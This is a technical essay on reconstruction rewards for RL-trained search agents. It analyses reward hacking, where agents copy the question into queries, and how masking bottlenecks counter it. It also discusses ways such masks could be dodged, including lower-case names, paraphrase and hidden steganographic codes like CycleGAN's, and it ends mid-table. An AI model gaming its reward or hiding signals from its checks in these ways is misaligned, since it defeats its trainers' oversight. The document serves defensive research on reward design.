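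Later queries can give some sign of this. "Adrian Smith" and "Chicago" don't appear in the user's question, so an agent that searches for them has probably picked them up from the results. Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the words new to a query had already appeared in the results of earlier searches. The figure was 78% when the agent narrowed its search and 21% when it sent a near-duplicate of the previous query. Near-duplicates made up about a third of all changes from one query to the next. The logs don't include the users' original questions or whether the searches succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often copying replaced real work. Some of the overlap may also come from names the agent already knew.

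Copying the input can weaken the training signal even when it doesn't harm the user. Once the trajectory contains a full copy, the ideal reward is the same whether the agent goes on to find the evidence or stops. The agent in the scientists example did the work, but this kind of reward would give it no incentive to do so again.

### How training strengthens copying

In the group of five attempts, GRPO reinforces the copied question in attempts 1 and 2 and discourages the queries that found Adrian Smith and Chicago in attempt 3.

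To see what happens as copying spreads, suppose for simplicity that all copies earn one reward and all real searches earn a lower one. The advantages then depend only on how many of the five attempts are copies, not on the gap between the two rewards.

| Copies in a group of five | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each real search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
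| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | (none left) |

A copy gets the largest boost when it is the only one in its group, so copying can spread even if it starts out rare. If the agent copies in 2% of its attempts, about 10% of groups will contain at least one copy. With 512 questions in each training step, that is about 49 groups. Once the agent has mostly stopped searching, the last real search in a group gets the heaviest penalty, which strongly discourages the agent from starting again.

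When all five attempts are copies with identical rewards, the agent learns nothing from the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that such ties are common in mathematics training, where answers are either right or wrong. Between 28% and 45% of the training batches in the study gave no useful signal. Runs with more of these batches early on tended to produce worse final models, even though the loss and accuracy curves looked stable throughout.

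With cosine rewards, exact ties are rare, so the updates usually continue after the useful signal has gone. GRPO adds a tiny constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group of G attempts add up to

Gσ² / (σ + ε)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose ε is one-millionth and five copies have rewards that differ by about a thousandth. The total is 4.99, almost the maximum of 5. GRPO therefore makes nearly full-sized updates in response to small variations in Gemini's wording. If these are random, they mostly cancel out over many groups. If exact copies score slightly higher than loose ones, the agent learns to copy more exactly. He and colleagues' warning measure typically counts only groups whose standard deviation is below one-millionth, so it would miss this. The average reward would meanwhile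 sit close to 1, as it would for an agent that searched perfectly.

The KL penalty discourages copying somewhat, but An and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.01, and it does little if the original model already tended to enter whole questions as queries. Still, the simplified case overstates the danger in practice, since their agents became less accurate but didn't fail outright when trained with unmasked queries. Gemini can reject some empty searches, and a copied question is sometimes a good query.

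### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

Designers can try to stop copying by penalizing it or removing the copied material. CycleGAN, the image system that turned horses into zebras and back, suggests that a model trained to preserve its input may then do so less visibly. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. As with the horses, the training required each map to look real and each photograph to be recoverable from the map made from it.

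These two demands conflict, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Many photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree fit the same map. A network that drew ordinary maps would lose these details and couldn't get them back.

Yet the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the second network put the dots back in the right places. Chu and colleagues saw similar recoveries with nearly every photograph they tried and with other image collections. When they increased the contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed a fine texture. A real map treated the same way had no such texture.

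They then added noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to notice by eye, was enough to cause nearly the maximum disruption. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over larger patches of the image, did much less damage. The second network was therefore relying mostly on the faint texture and very little on the visible roads and buildings.

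In another test, they edited a tree into a grass field at one of two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map didn't always produce a tree, so the signal wasn't simply a set of reusable patterns, one for each object.

CycleGAN passed both of its checks without solving the intended problem. The realism check kept the first network from visibly pasting the photograph into the map, but it didn't catch small changes to the map. Because the network was still rewarded when the photograph could be recovered, it learned to encode the photograph's details in those changes.

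### Hidden codes and frozen reconstructors

A search agent could develop a similar code in its choice of words. If masking hides the building's name, the agent might write "residents" in queries about the Burj Khalifa and "population" in queries about the Shanghai Tower. Both queries would look normal to a person, but a reconstructor that had learned the convention could tell which building the question was about. Three such two-way choices could distinguish all eight questions. Removing the copied words doesn't remove this incentive, because the reward still rises whenever the reconstructor guesses better.

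The reconstructor must be able to decode the hidden signal, however, and CycleGAN's could learn to do so because both networks were trained together. Chu and colleagues took the network that turns maps into photographs and adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until the network produced a photograph of their choice. The altered map looked the same as the original. As CycleGAN's training went on, smaller alterations were enough, which suggests that this network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals.

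Freezing the reconstructor stops this joint learning. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener tries to identify it. They expected a fixed listener to keep the speaker closer to ordinary English than a listener that learned alongside it would. In the search example, a frozen Gemini would treat "residents" and "population" as near-synonyms, so the agent would gain nothing by alternating between them. The danger is greater when designers have to train the reconstructor, as they do for explanations of a model's internal states.

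A frozen reconstructor still has quirks that an agent can learn to exploit. Chu and colleagues' altered maps worked without any change to the network that read them. Chu and colleagues could calculate exactly how each pixel affected the network's output. A search agent learns only from the score of each attempt, but a training run provides hundreds of thousands of scores. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) describes speakers that exploited listeners' overconfidence and developed conventions that other listeners couldn't follow. Speakers trained with a group of listeners avoided the problem.

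The agent can also rely on knowledge that the reconstructor already has. If masking hides "Burj Khalifa", the agent can write "the world's tallest building", which contains no name to mask. A human reader would also recognize the building from this description, so this is ordinary leakage in different words.

Freezing the reconstructor does not prevent plain copying, because any competent reader can decode copied text. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, trained a speaker to summarise a passage for a frozen listener, which then answered a question about the passage. They recognised that the speaker could succeed by reproducing the whole passage, so they tried penalising summaries that were long or to which the listener assigned low probability. A frozen reconstructor needs a similar restriction on what the agent can pass to it.

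## Hiding copied words: dropping the final response and masking entities

An and colleagues place a restriction of this kind, called a bottleneck, between the agent and the reconstructor. Before Gemini reads a trajectory, software deletes the final response and replaces the names in each search query with type tags, such as [LOC] for a location. It leaves the search results unchanged. The agent still searches with its full queries and the user still gets the full response, so the bottleneck changes only the reward.

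### What the reconstructor reads

Here is the complete search from the Burj Khalifa example, before and after the bottleneck.

| Step | Full trajectory | What the reconstructor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa? | Who is the architect of the [LOC]? |
| Result 1 | Adrian Smith is the chief architect who designed the Burj Khalifa | Same text |
| Query 2 | Where was Adrian Smith born? | Where was [PER] born? |
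| Result 2 | Adrian Smith was born in Chicago | Same text |
| Query 3 | What is the population of Chicago? | What is the population of [LOC]? |
| Result 3 | Chicago has about 2.7 million people | Same text |
| Final response | The architect, Adrian Smith, was born in Chicago, which has about 2.7 million people | Nothing |

A reader can fill in every tag from the result below it. The first result gives the building and its architect, the second the architect's birthplace, and the third the city's population. The reader can then reconstruct the user's question by joining the three steps.

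Deleting the final response stops the agent from earning a reward by restating the question there. It also removes the reward for guessing from memory, because if the agent answers without searching, the reconstructor has no text to work from. However, a wrong answer after a good search does not lower the agent's reward.

Masking gives the search results back some of their influence. With the eight equally likely questions, a masked copy reveals only 2 of the 3 bits. Writing Ã for the masked queries and O for the results, and assuming that the results identify the building,

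I(Q; O | Ã) = H(Q | Ã) − H(Q | Ã, O) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A blank page no longer earns the full reward. A page that merely repeats the building's name can still supply the missing bit, though.

The scientists example shows the benefit more clearly. The agent's first query copies the question, which the mask turns into "Which scientist lived longer, [PER1] or [PER2]?" The first result gives Edward Keonjian's dates, so it helps the reconstructor fill in only one of the two tags. The agent's second query, which the reconstructor sees as "[PER1] lifespan", returns George Adomian's dates and helps it fill in the other. Masking therefore restores the incentive for that second search.

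Deleting or masking text can't add information about the question. If ψ(T) is the trajectory after the bottleneck, then

I(Q; T) ≥ I(Q; ψ(T)) ≥ H(Q) + E[log q(Q | ψ(T))]

A log-likelihood reward computed on the masked text would therefore still give a lower bound on the information in the full trajectory. The bound is intentionally looser, because copying could supply much of the information it leaves out. The cosine reward used by An and colleagues has no such guarantee, with or without the mask.

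### Why the masked queries stay

Deleting the queries altogether would remove more leakage, but the results often don't show what the agent was looking for. A page about Chicago may give its area, mayor and founding year as well as its population. The masked query "What is the population of [LOC]?" shows which of these facts mattered. In An and colleagues' comparison, agents trained with masked queries and results had an average accuracy of 0.606, compared with 0.584 when the reconstructor saw only the results.

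The tags also keep useful information that deleting the names would lose. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, compared ways of hiding names from a model that checks claims against evidence. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, so that it couldn't rely on associations with particular names. Accuracy was 40.23% when they deleted the names, 46.27% when they replaced them with type tags, and 53.59% when they numbered the tags so that a name in the claim kept its number in the evidence. When they swapped the datasets, the figures were 33.33%, 35.72% and 46.47%. However, on one of the two datasets, plain tags did better than numbered ones when the model was both trained and tested on that dataset. The evidence for search agents is indirect, because the fact-checking model was trained on masked text, whereas Gemini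 reads it without further training.

An and colleagues' examples also use numbered tags, but they don't make clear whether a name keeps the same number throughout the trajectory or the numbering restarts with each query. In the Burj Khalifa search, continuous numbering would make the building [LOC1] and Chicago [LOC2]. If the numbering restarted, both would be [LOC1], and a careless reader might think the agent had asked for the building's population.

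### What the recogniser leaves visible

An and colleagues find the names with bert-base-NER, a small language model that labels each word in a text. It labels four types of name: people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous, according to Hugging Face's *bert-base-NER* page. The model was trained on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text labelled with these types. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* says that words outside a name are labelled O. The miscellaneous type includes events, works of art and nationalities, according to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), so "Wenji", the title of a piece of music, and "Australian" both become [MISC] in An and colleagues' examples.

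Masking hides only names, so dates, quantities, common nouns and the structure of the question stay visible. For example, "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?" becomes "Which pianist born in 1954 composed [MISC1]?", with only one of its seven words removed.

Other systems hide more. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a search model by blanking out part of a sentence and rewarding the model for finding documents that helped to fill the gap. It chose what to blank out using a recogniser trained on the same news collection and a pattern-matching rule for dates. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents on a similar task and used a language model to pick out numbers and specialised terms as well as names and dates. Both methods were designed to create gaps that a model could fill only by looking something up, but either would also hide "1954" from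 a reconstructor, while probably leaving the words "pianist", "born" and "composed".

Guu and colleagues also excluded documents that contained the original sentence without the gap, because the search model would otherwise have learned to look for exact matches. An and colleagues leave the search results whole and don't describe a similar filter. If a quiz site prints the user's question, a search that finds the page will reveal the masked words, even if the page doesn't give the answer.

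The recogniser, bert-base-NER, also misses about 8% of the names in news articles from the same collection as its training data. It may do worse on other kinds of text, according to its Hugging Face page. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) reports that the collection's English articles date from August 1996 to August 1997. Search queries are shorter than news sentences and often ungrammatical, and they contain many names that were unknown in 1997.

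Missing capital letters may be a bigger problem. One of An and colleagues' two training datasets is Natural Questions, which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built from real Google searches. The examples in their paper, *Natural Questions*, are in lower case, such as "how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio". The recogniser is a "cased" model, which treats "Cleveland" and "cleveland" as different inputs, and it was trained on text in which names have capitals.

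Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, trained a different recogniser on the same news collection and tested it on the usual articles, then on the same articles in lower case. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 92.45 to 34.46. When they trained it on both versions of the text, it scored 89.31 on lower-case text and lost less than a point on ordinary text.

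An and colleagues don't report how many names they masked or whether they restored missing capitals. The agent may capitalise names itself, since language models tend to do so even when the user doesn't. But if lower-case names do go unmasked, lower-case queries will tend to earn higher rewards, and GRPO will make them more common. The agent would then learn to avoid the mask by writing in lower case. Training the recogniser on both capitalised and lower-case text, as Mayhew and colleagues did, would be an easy precaution.

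### Questions without a name

Some questions contain nothing for the mask to hide. One of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' examples, "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s", has no person, organisation, location or title, so even a perfect recogniser would leave it unchanged. If an agent pastes it into the search box, the reconstructor receives the complete question, just as it would without a mask.

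An and colleagues don't say what share of their training questions are like this. The problem is probably worse for requests about a general subject, such as the causes of inflation or the side effects of a class of drugs. Deleting the final response doesn't help either, because the leak is in the query. Whether the copy earns a high reward then depends on what Gemini does with the full question.

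### The instruction to reply "N/A"

An and colleagues' prompt opens with the principle "No Evidence, No Question". It tells Gemini to reconstruct a question only if the search results show unambiguously what each tag stands for and support the details that remain visible in the queries. Otherwise, Gemini must reply "N/A".

In the *Wenji* example, both checks fail because the page is about a composer born in 1937 and never names the piece. An and colleagues don't print Gemini's reply.

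Masking alone probably wouldn't have given this attempt its low reward. The page names another piece, *Sanmenxia Changxiangqu*, so a reader who simply filled the gap might have guessed "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Sanmenxia Changxiangqu?" That guess keeps six of the original's seven words and would probably get a fairly high cosine score, but a reader who follows the prompt has to reject it. The same rule could protect the railroad question, since results that discuss railroads but not their owners should lead to "N/A".

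Some of the protection against copying therefore depends on Gemini's judgement of the evidence, which is weaker protection than removing text. Gemini can't copy a name that the mask has hidden, but it can see "1954" and has to avoid using it without support. A reconstructor that follows instructions less reliably would let more copying through. An and colleagues vary what the reconstructor reads but don't report a run without the "N/A" rule, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from the mask. Training four agents, one with both the mask and the rule, one with neither, and one with each alone, would separate the two effects.

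A search can also earn a low reward without copying or an "N/A". In another of An and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the county of a village on the Isis River, 75 miles from an Australian city of about 225,000 people. The agent identifies the city as Hobart, finds a locality on the river, and looks up a distance. It never searches for the county, and none of its queries mentions the 75 miles. Gemini might guess that the user wanted the distance rather than the county, which would explain the low reward An and colleagues report.

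The "N/A" rule can also make training less effective. If the scoring model treats "N/A" like any other guess, all attempts at the same question that end in "N/A" get the same reward, whether they found nothing or missed a single detail. If all five attempts end this way, the agent learns nothing from the question. Strict rules reduce the reward for copying, but they also remove the partial credit that could help a weak agent improve.

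### The five attempts after masking

In the earlier group of five, attempts 1 and 2 pasted in the question and found nothing useful, while the other three did some real searching. Suppose the bottleneck and the "N/A" rule change the rewards as follows, again using invented numbers.

| Attempt | Type | Reward before | Reward after | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.26 | −0.55 |
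| 2 | Copy | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.16 | −1.37 |
| 3 | Real search | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.55 | 1.56 |
| 4 | Real search | 0.55 | 0.52 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | Real search | 0.50 | 0.47 | −1.06 | −0.23 |

The new mean reward is 0.484, and the standard deviation is about 0.062. Attempt 3's reward is slightly lower than before because the masked queries are harder to read, but GRPO now increases the probability of its queries the most. GRPO makes both copies less likely. It also makes attempt 5 slightly less likely, since its reward was below the group average.

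The improvement depends on the copies scoring lower than the real searches. Suppose the search results repeat the hidden names and Gemini counts them as evidence, so that the copies score 0.60 and 0.57 while the real searches score the same as in the table. The mask would appear effective, because the copies would lose more than a third of their original reward. But their advantages would be 1.10 and 0.47, compared with 0.68, −0.59 and −1.66 for the real searches, so copying would still spread.

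The rewards are also closer together than they were before masking. Attempts 1 and 5 differ by only 0.02, and a slightly different guess from Gemini could reverse their order. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this difference would affect the update as much as a gap about three times as large did before masking.

### How much to hide

A designer could respond to the gaps by masking more. Hiding dates and numbers seems fairly safe, since the search results can often supply them. Hiding common nouns is riskier. If "What is the population of [LOC]?" becomes "What is the [NOUN] of [LOC]?", the reader has to work out which fact the agent wanted from a page of facts about Chicago. Rewards would then fall for good searches as well as for copies, and random differences between guesses would influence training more.

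Suntwal and colleagues tried something similar in one condition, where they used numbered name tags and also replaced ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories such as "artifact" and "motion". Compared with numbered name tags alone, this raised accuracy from 46.47% to 51.77% in one direction between the datasets and lowered it from 53.59% to 46.71% in the other. They concluded that the right level of masking was unclear and might depend on the subject matter.

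Shared words can be useful as well as misleading. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) trained a search model to match sentences with the passages they came from. If they left each sentence in its passage, the model could succeed by matching words, but if they always removed it, the model never learned that shared words are evidence of a good match. They therefore removed it in 90% of cases. Accuracy on Natural Questions was almost 10 points lower when they always removed the sentence and 6 points lower when they never did.

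The 90% figure doesn't carry over to a frozen reconstructor, which learns nothing from the masked text. But the agent does learn from the rewards, and it needs to keep using the user's words when they make good queries. Masking names allows this, because typing "Burj Khalifa" into a search doesn't itself change the reward. How much else to hide depends on the questions. For the two scientists, hiding the names was enough to make the second search worthwhile. For the railroad question, masking names hides nothing, and a mask that covered "owned" and "railroads" would also hide the information an honest agent was looking for.

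## Other ways to limit what the reconstructor can use

Researchers who work on paraphrasing, summarising, robotics and teaching have had similar problems with copying and have tried methods other than masking. Some limit how much text the reconstructor can read or where that text comes from, while others change the score without changing the text.

### Putting a price on information

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, put a price on information instead of listing words to remove. Let X be the raw input, Y the target that matters, and M a compressed version of X. Their method looks for the M that makes this quantity as small as possible:

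I(X; M) − β I(M; Y)

The first term penalizes information kept about the raw input, and the second rewards information kept about the target. The weight β sets the trade-off, so one more bit about the target justifies keeping up to β more bits about the input.

Suppose people phrase each of the eight questions about the two towers in two equally common ways. The text then has an entropy of 4 bits, 3 for the meaning and 1 for the phrasing. If the target is the meaning, keeping the full text gives 4 − 3β, keeping only the meaning gives 3 − 3β, and keeping nothing gives 0. Dropping the phrasing always lowers the value by one bit, but keeping the meaning is better than keeping nothing only if β is above 1. In real sentences, meaning and phrasing are harder to separate, so a higher β usually means keeping some of the phrasing too.

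A reconstruction reward doesn't fit this formula directly, because the input and the target are both the user's question. The designer needs something else to represent the question's meaning. *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) uses a translation. An encoder turns an English sentence into vectors, one decoder translates the vectors into French, and another tries to recover the English. The encoder is trained to help the French decoder and hinder the English one, so that the vectors would keep the meaning and lose the wording. The paper's preferred setting corresponds to a β of about 2.7.

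The second decoder's failures are evidence only if it is trained to succeed. Ormazabal and colleagues therefore never trained it to fail, and they used 70% of the training batches to improve it while keeping the encoder frozen.

Their results on 993 pairs of English sentences show how well copying can do on a measure of meaning. Copying the input word for word scored 23.0 on BLEU against a human paraphrase, higher than a second human paraphrase (19.8) and their own system in its most varied setting (13.2). They also used a combined score, 0.7 times this BLEU score minus 0.3 times the overlap with the input. On the combined score, copying fell to −13.9, while their system scored 1.05 and the second human paraphrase 8.43.

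The extra variety reduced accuracy. Human judges rated the most varied setting the least faithful and least fluent of the four systems they compared. One paraphrase turned the "National Youth League" into the "National League of Youth", which could cause a reconstructor to identify the wrong organisation.

### When two inputs share an output

Ormazabal and colleagues also found a flaw in the round trip itself. The Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela" can mean "He will go to school" or "She will go to school". A system that translates into Spanish and back may therefore treat the two English sentences as paraphrases. They show that the probability of turning sentence a into sentence b is P(b) × S(a, b), where

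S(a, b) = Σ P(y | a) P(y | b) / P(y)

and the sum runs over all possible translations y. One likely translation in common is enough to make S large, even if the other translations differ.

Suppose the two English sentences are equally common, and the translator leaves out the pronoun 90% of the time. The similarity between them is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.9, so the round trip changes "he" to "she" with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. To prevent this, Ormazabal and colleagues require every translation to be equally probable for both sentences. "He" and "she" fail this test because the rarer translations that include the pronoun are not equally probable for both. Enforcing the requirement exactly is impractical, and their trained system only approximates it.

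A search agent that stops after finding the architect's birthplace creates the same ambiguity, so its reward depends partly on which question the reconstructor guesses. Any bottleneck can make this ambiguity more common, because trajectories that differ only in the removed text become identical.

### Reading only what the environment returned

Another option is to hide the agent's actions and show the reconstructor only their effects. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did this with simulated robots that had no task to perform. At the start of each episode they gave the agent a random skill number, K. A second model, the discriminator, tried to infer the number from the state of the simulation, S. The reward was

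log q(K | S) − log p(K)

With six equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator does no better than chance, and log 6, about 1.79, if it is certain and right. This is a reconstruction reward in which the discriminator reconstructs the skill number. The robots learned to run, hop and flip because these movements are easy to tell apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues hid the actions because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. If a robotic arm grips a cup harder and the cup doesn't move, the extra force is invisible. Without this rule, the agent could signal its skill number through the force of its grip. Their full objective, with A for the actions, is

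I(S; K) + H(A | S) − I(A; K | S)

The last term penalises anything the actions reveal about the skill beyond what the state shows. For a search agent, it would penalise a copied question to the extent that the search results don't support it.

Even when the actions are hidden, the agent can still use a hidden code, because a tiny difference between states is enough to identify a skill and the discriminator learns alongside the agent. To counter this, Eysenbach and colleagues reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. The randomness masks small differences, so the skills have to lead to clearly different states. Added noise similarly masked the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps.

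States are a less reliable guide for search agents, so An and colleagues keep the masked queries alongside the results. Another weakness, described in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that intermediate states can identify a skill even if every skill ends in the same place. Similarly, a search agent could visit pages that identify the question but stop before finding the answer.

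*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) trains an AI tutor by rewarding it when a frozen student model gets better at a type of mathematics problem. After the lesson, the student attempts a new variant of the problem and sees the conversation with every tutor message replaced by "(hidden)", so it can use only what it wrote itself. The student doesn't reconstruct the tutor's input, but hiding the messages serves the same purpose as limiting a reconstructor, since a tutor could otherwise raise the reward by stating the solution.

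The restriction didn't stop the tutor from stating the solution, though. When Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with this test alone, it gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, and the student improved as much as with a tutor that withheld it. Giving the solution away neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers therefore added a judge model that checks for factual errors and for giving away the solution. The tutor receives a fixed penalty for either, however much the student improves.

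An earlier tutor, from *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), also had a judge that looked for leaked solutions. But its student could see the whole conversation when tested on the original problem, so leaking raised one part of the reward while the penalty lowered another, and the designers had to balance the two. Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words and could use one setting for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters. For a search agent, this suggests that masking may remove the benefit of pasting in the question without stopping the agent from doing it.

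### Short outputs and missing keywords

Under a length limit, copied words take up space that more useful words could fill. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) combined a length limit with a fill-in-the-blank test to train a summariser without example summaries. They blanked out every occurrence of 15 keywords in a news article. A frozen "coverage" model read the summary and tried to fill in the blanks, and the summariser earned a reward based on the share filled correctly. A second frozen model rewarded fluent writing. Unlike An and colleagues, who mask the agent's output, Laban and colleagues masked the input that the coverage model had to restore.

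Without a length limit, the summariser could copy the whole article, and the coverage model could use the copy to fill every blank. A limit of 10, 24 or 46 words forces the summariser to select what to include. The coverage model filled 64.9% of the blanks when given the first 46 words of an article, and 72.6% when given human-written summaries of similar length. But at around 24 words, the article's opening did slightly better (53.7%) than human-written summaries (52.5%).

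One summariser still learned to copy from the article during the first two of its ten days of training, and only then learned to cover more of it. The finished 46-word model copied passages averaging 7.8 words, compared with 14.8 and 25.2 for two earlier systems and 4.2 for human writers. However, in a sample of 200 summaries, 24% of the model's summaries contained inaccurate information, compared with 11% for the system that copied the longest passages.

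The summariser also found a shortcut in which it wrote every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z" and inserted keywords from the article, often inaccurately. Laban and colleagues therefore penalised any summary with a word that had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

Length limits are less useful when the input is short. The question about the architect's birthplace has 16 words, and the longest query in the complete search has eight. A limit of eight words would block a full copy of the question and allow every query in that search. But it would also allow "Burj Khalifa architect birthplace population", which keeps the question's meaning in five words and reveals all 3 bits.

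Laban and colleagues also subtract the share of blanks that the coverage model can fill with an empty summary, which averaged 33.4%. This makes scores easier to compare between articles but doesn't affect training. Their algorithm compares two summaries of the same article, so the subtracted amount cancels out, as it would in GRPO. Subtracting an amount can change what an agent learns only if the amount differs between attempts at the same question.

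### Penalties for shared words

An overlap penalty does differ between attempts. For example, a trainer could take the share of the question's words that appear in the queries, multiply it by 0.3, and subtract the result from the reward. The penalty for a pasted question is 0.30. But the three queries in the complete search together contain 11 of the question's 12 distinct words, so their penalty is 0.275, almost as large.

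Measuring the overlap of each query separately works better. The highest overlap for any query in the complete search is 6 of 12, so penalising only the worst query would lower the honest agent's reward by 0.15 and the copying agent's by 0.30. The penalty would still apply to harmless copies, such as the first query about the two scientists, and would miss paraphrased copies.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, base their penalty on how predictable the explanation is to a student model, rather than on shared words. Their teacher model sees a problem and its solution and writes an explanation. The reward rises with the probability that the student gives to the solution after reading the explanation, so the teacher could earn it by repeating the solution. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which compares the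 teacher's next-word probabilities with those of a student that has seen the problem and the explanation so far but not the solution. A solution given without supporting reasoning would be improbable to the student, which would lower the teacher's reward. The penalty includes the largest single divergence as well as the average, so a long explanation can't dilute one unsupported step.

Student models trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 46.6% for students trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The method also transfers poorly to search, because the reconstructor starts without the question and would assign a low probability to even a sensible first query about the Burj Khalifa.

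### Subtracting what the leak gives away

A more direct approach is to measure how much the leaking part reveals by itself and subtract that. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for models that explain their answers. A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the answer from the task and the explanation, which is easy if the explanation states the answer outright.

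Hase and colleagues run the simulator three times for each example, once with the task and explanation, once with the task alone, and once with the explanation alone. If the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate how much adding the explanation to the task improves the simulator's accuracy in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and average the two figures with equal weight. The table gives an invented example.

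| Group | Explanations | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 40 | 50 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| All | 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 points |

The plain gain is 40 points, but the adjusted score is (50 + 0) / 2 = 25, because the explanations helped only when they leaked the answer. The adjustment doesn't treat leaking as a fault in itself, since many good explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset and 97% in another leak the answer.

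They also used the idea as a training reward:

α p(answer | task, explanation) − (1 − α) p(answer | explanation)

A version that updated the explaining model directly through the simulator reduced leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% in one case, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable.

For a search agent, the equivalent would be to score a reconstruction made from the queries and results, then subtract the score of one made from the queries alone. In its ideal form, the difference measures I(Q; O | A), which is zero when the question is copied into the queries but can also be close to zero for a good search.

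A trainer could instead subtract from the reward the information that the most revealing query alone provides about the question. In the example with eight questions, the copying agent would earn 3 − 3 = 0 bits and the step-by-step agent 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The agent could still get around this by splitting the copied question between two queries. The search about the two scientists would also lose its reward because it began with a full copy.

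Later work on explanations subtracted a different baseline. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a restatement of the question and answer that adds no reasoning, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep them. An explanation scores above zero only if it makes the answer more predictable than the restatement does. But the restatement already contains the answer, which may leave little for a good explanation to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this score on true-or-false questions and found that human-written explanations scored −0.038, while bare statements of the answer scored 0.147. The leakage-adjusted score from Hase and colleagues was undefined for the bare statements because all of them leaked, which left the non-leaking group empty.

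Jiang and colleagues train the evaluator to ignore words that leak the answer. They first train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. This model is too weak to follow the reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably the leaking ones. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, right or wrong. They then train the evaluator on all the versions, so it learns not to rely on the rewritten words. The table compares its scores with those of an evaluator trained without this method.

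| Explanation | Unprotected evaluator | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

RORA gives the human-written facts almost the same score whether or not the answer follows them, as it should. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the words because masks leave clues. For example, a gap before an English verb in an unexpected form may show that the missing word was a negation. Their models learned to use such clues. The type tags in masked search queries leave similar clues, but these are intentional.

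RORA would be hard to use as a reward for search agents because it needs labelled examples and a manageable set of possible answers, and a user can ask almost anything. Jiang and colleagues used it to score finished explanations, but an agent in training would have an incentive to find leaking words that the small model had missed.

### Paraphrasing before reconstruction

A designer could also have a separate model reword the agent's queries before the reconstructor reads them. This would disrupt a code that depends on exact wording. For example, a paraphraser that swapped "residents" and "population" unpredictably would stop the agent from using them to signal which tower the question was about. Chen and colleagues similarly paraphrased some of the restatements they had built from a fixed template, so that the evaluator wouldn't learn the pattern.

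Paraphrasing does much less against ordinary copying, because a good paraphrase of the question keeps its meaning. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the unprotected evaluator scored the restated question and answer at 0.505 and useful facts at 0.121. Paraphrasing also adds a model call for each query, and the paraphraser might damage names, as Ormazabal and colleagues' system did. Masking the names first would avoid that.

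The table matches the main leaks in a search trajectory with the restrictions that address them.

| Leakage channel | Restrictions that address it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
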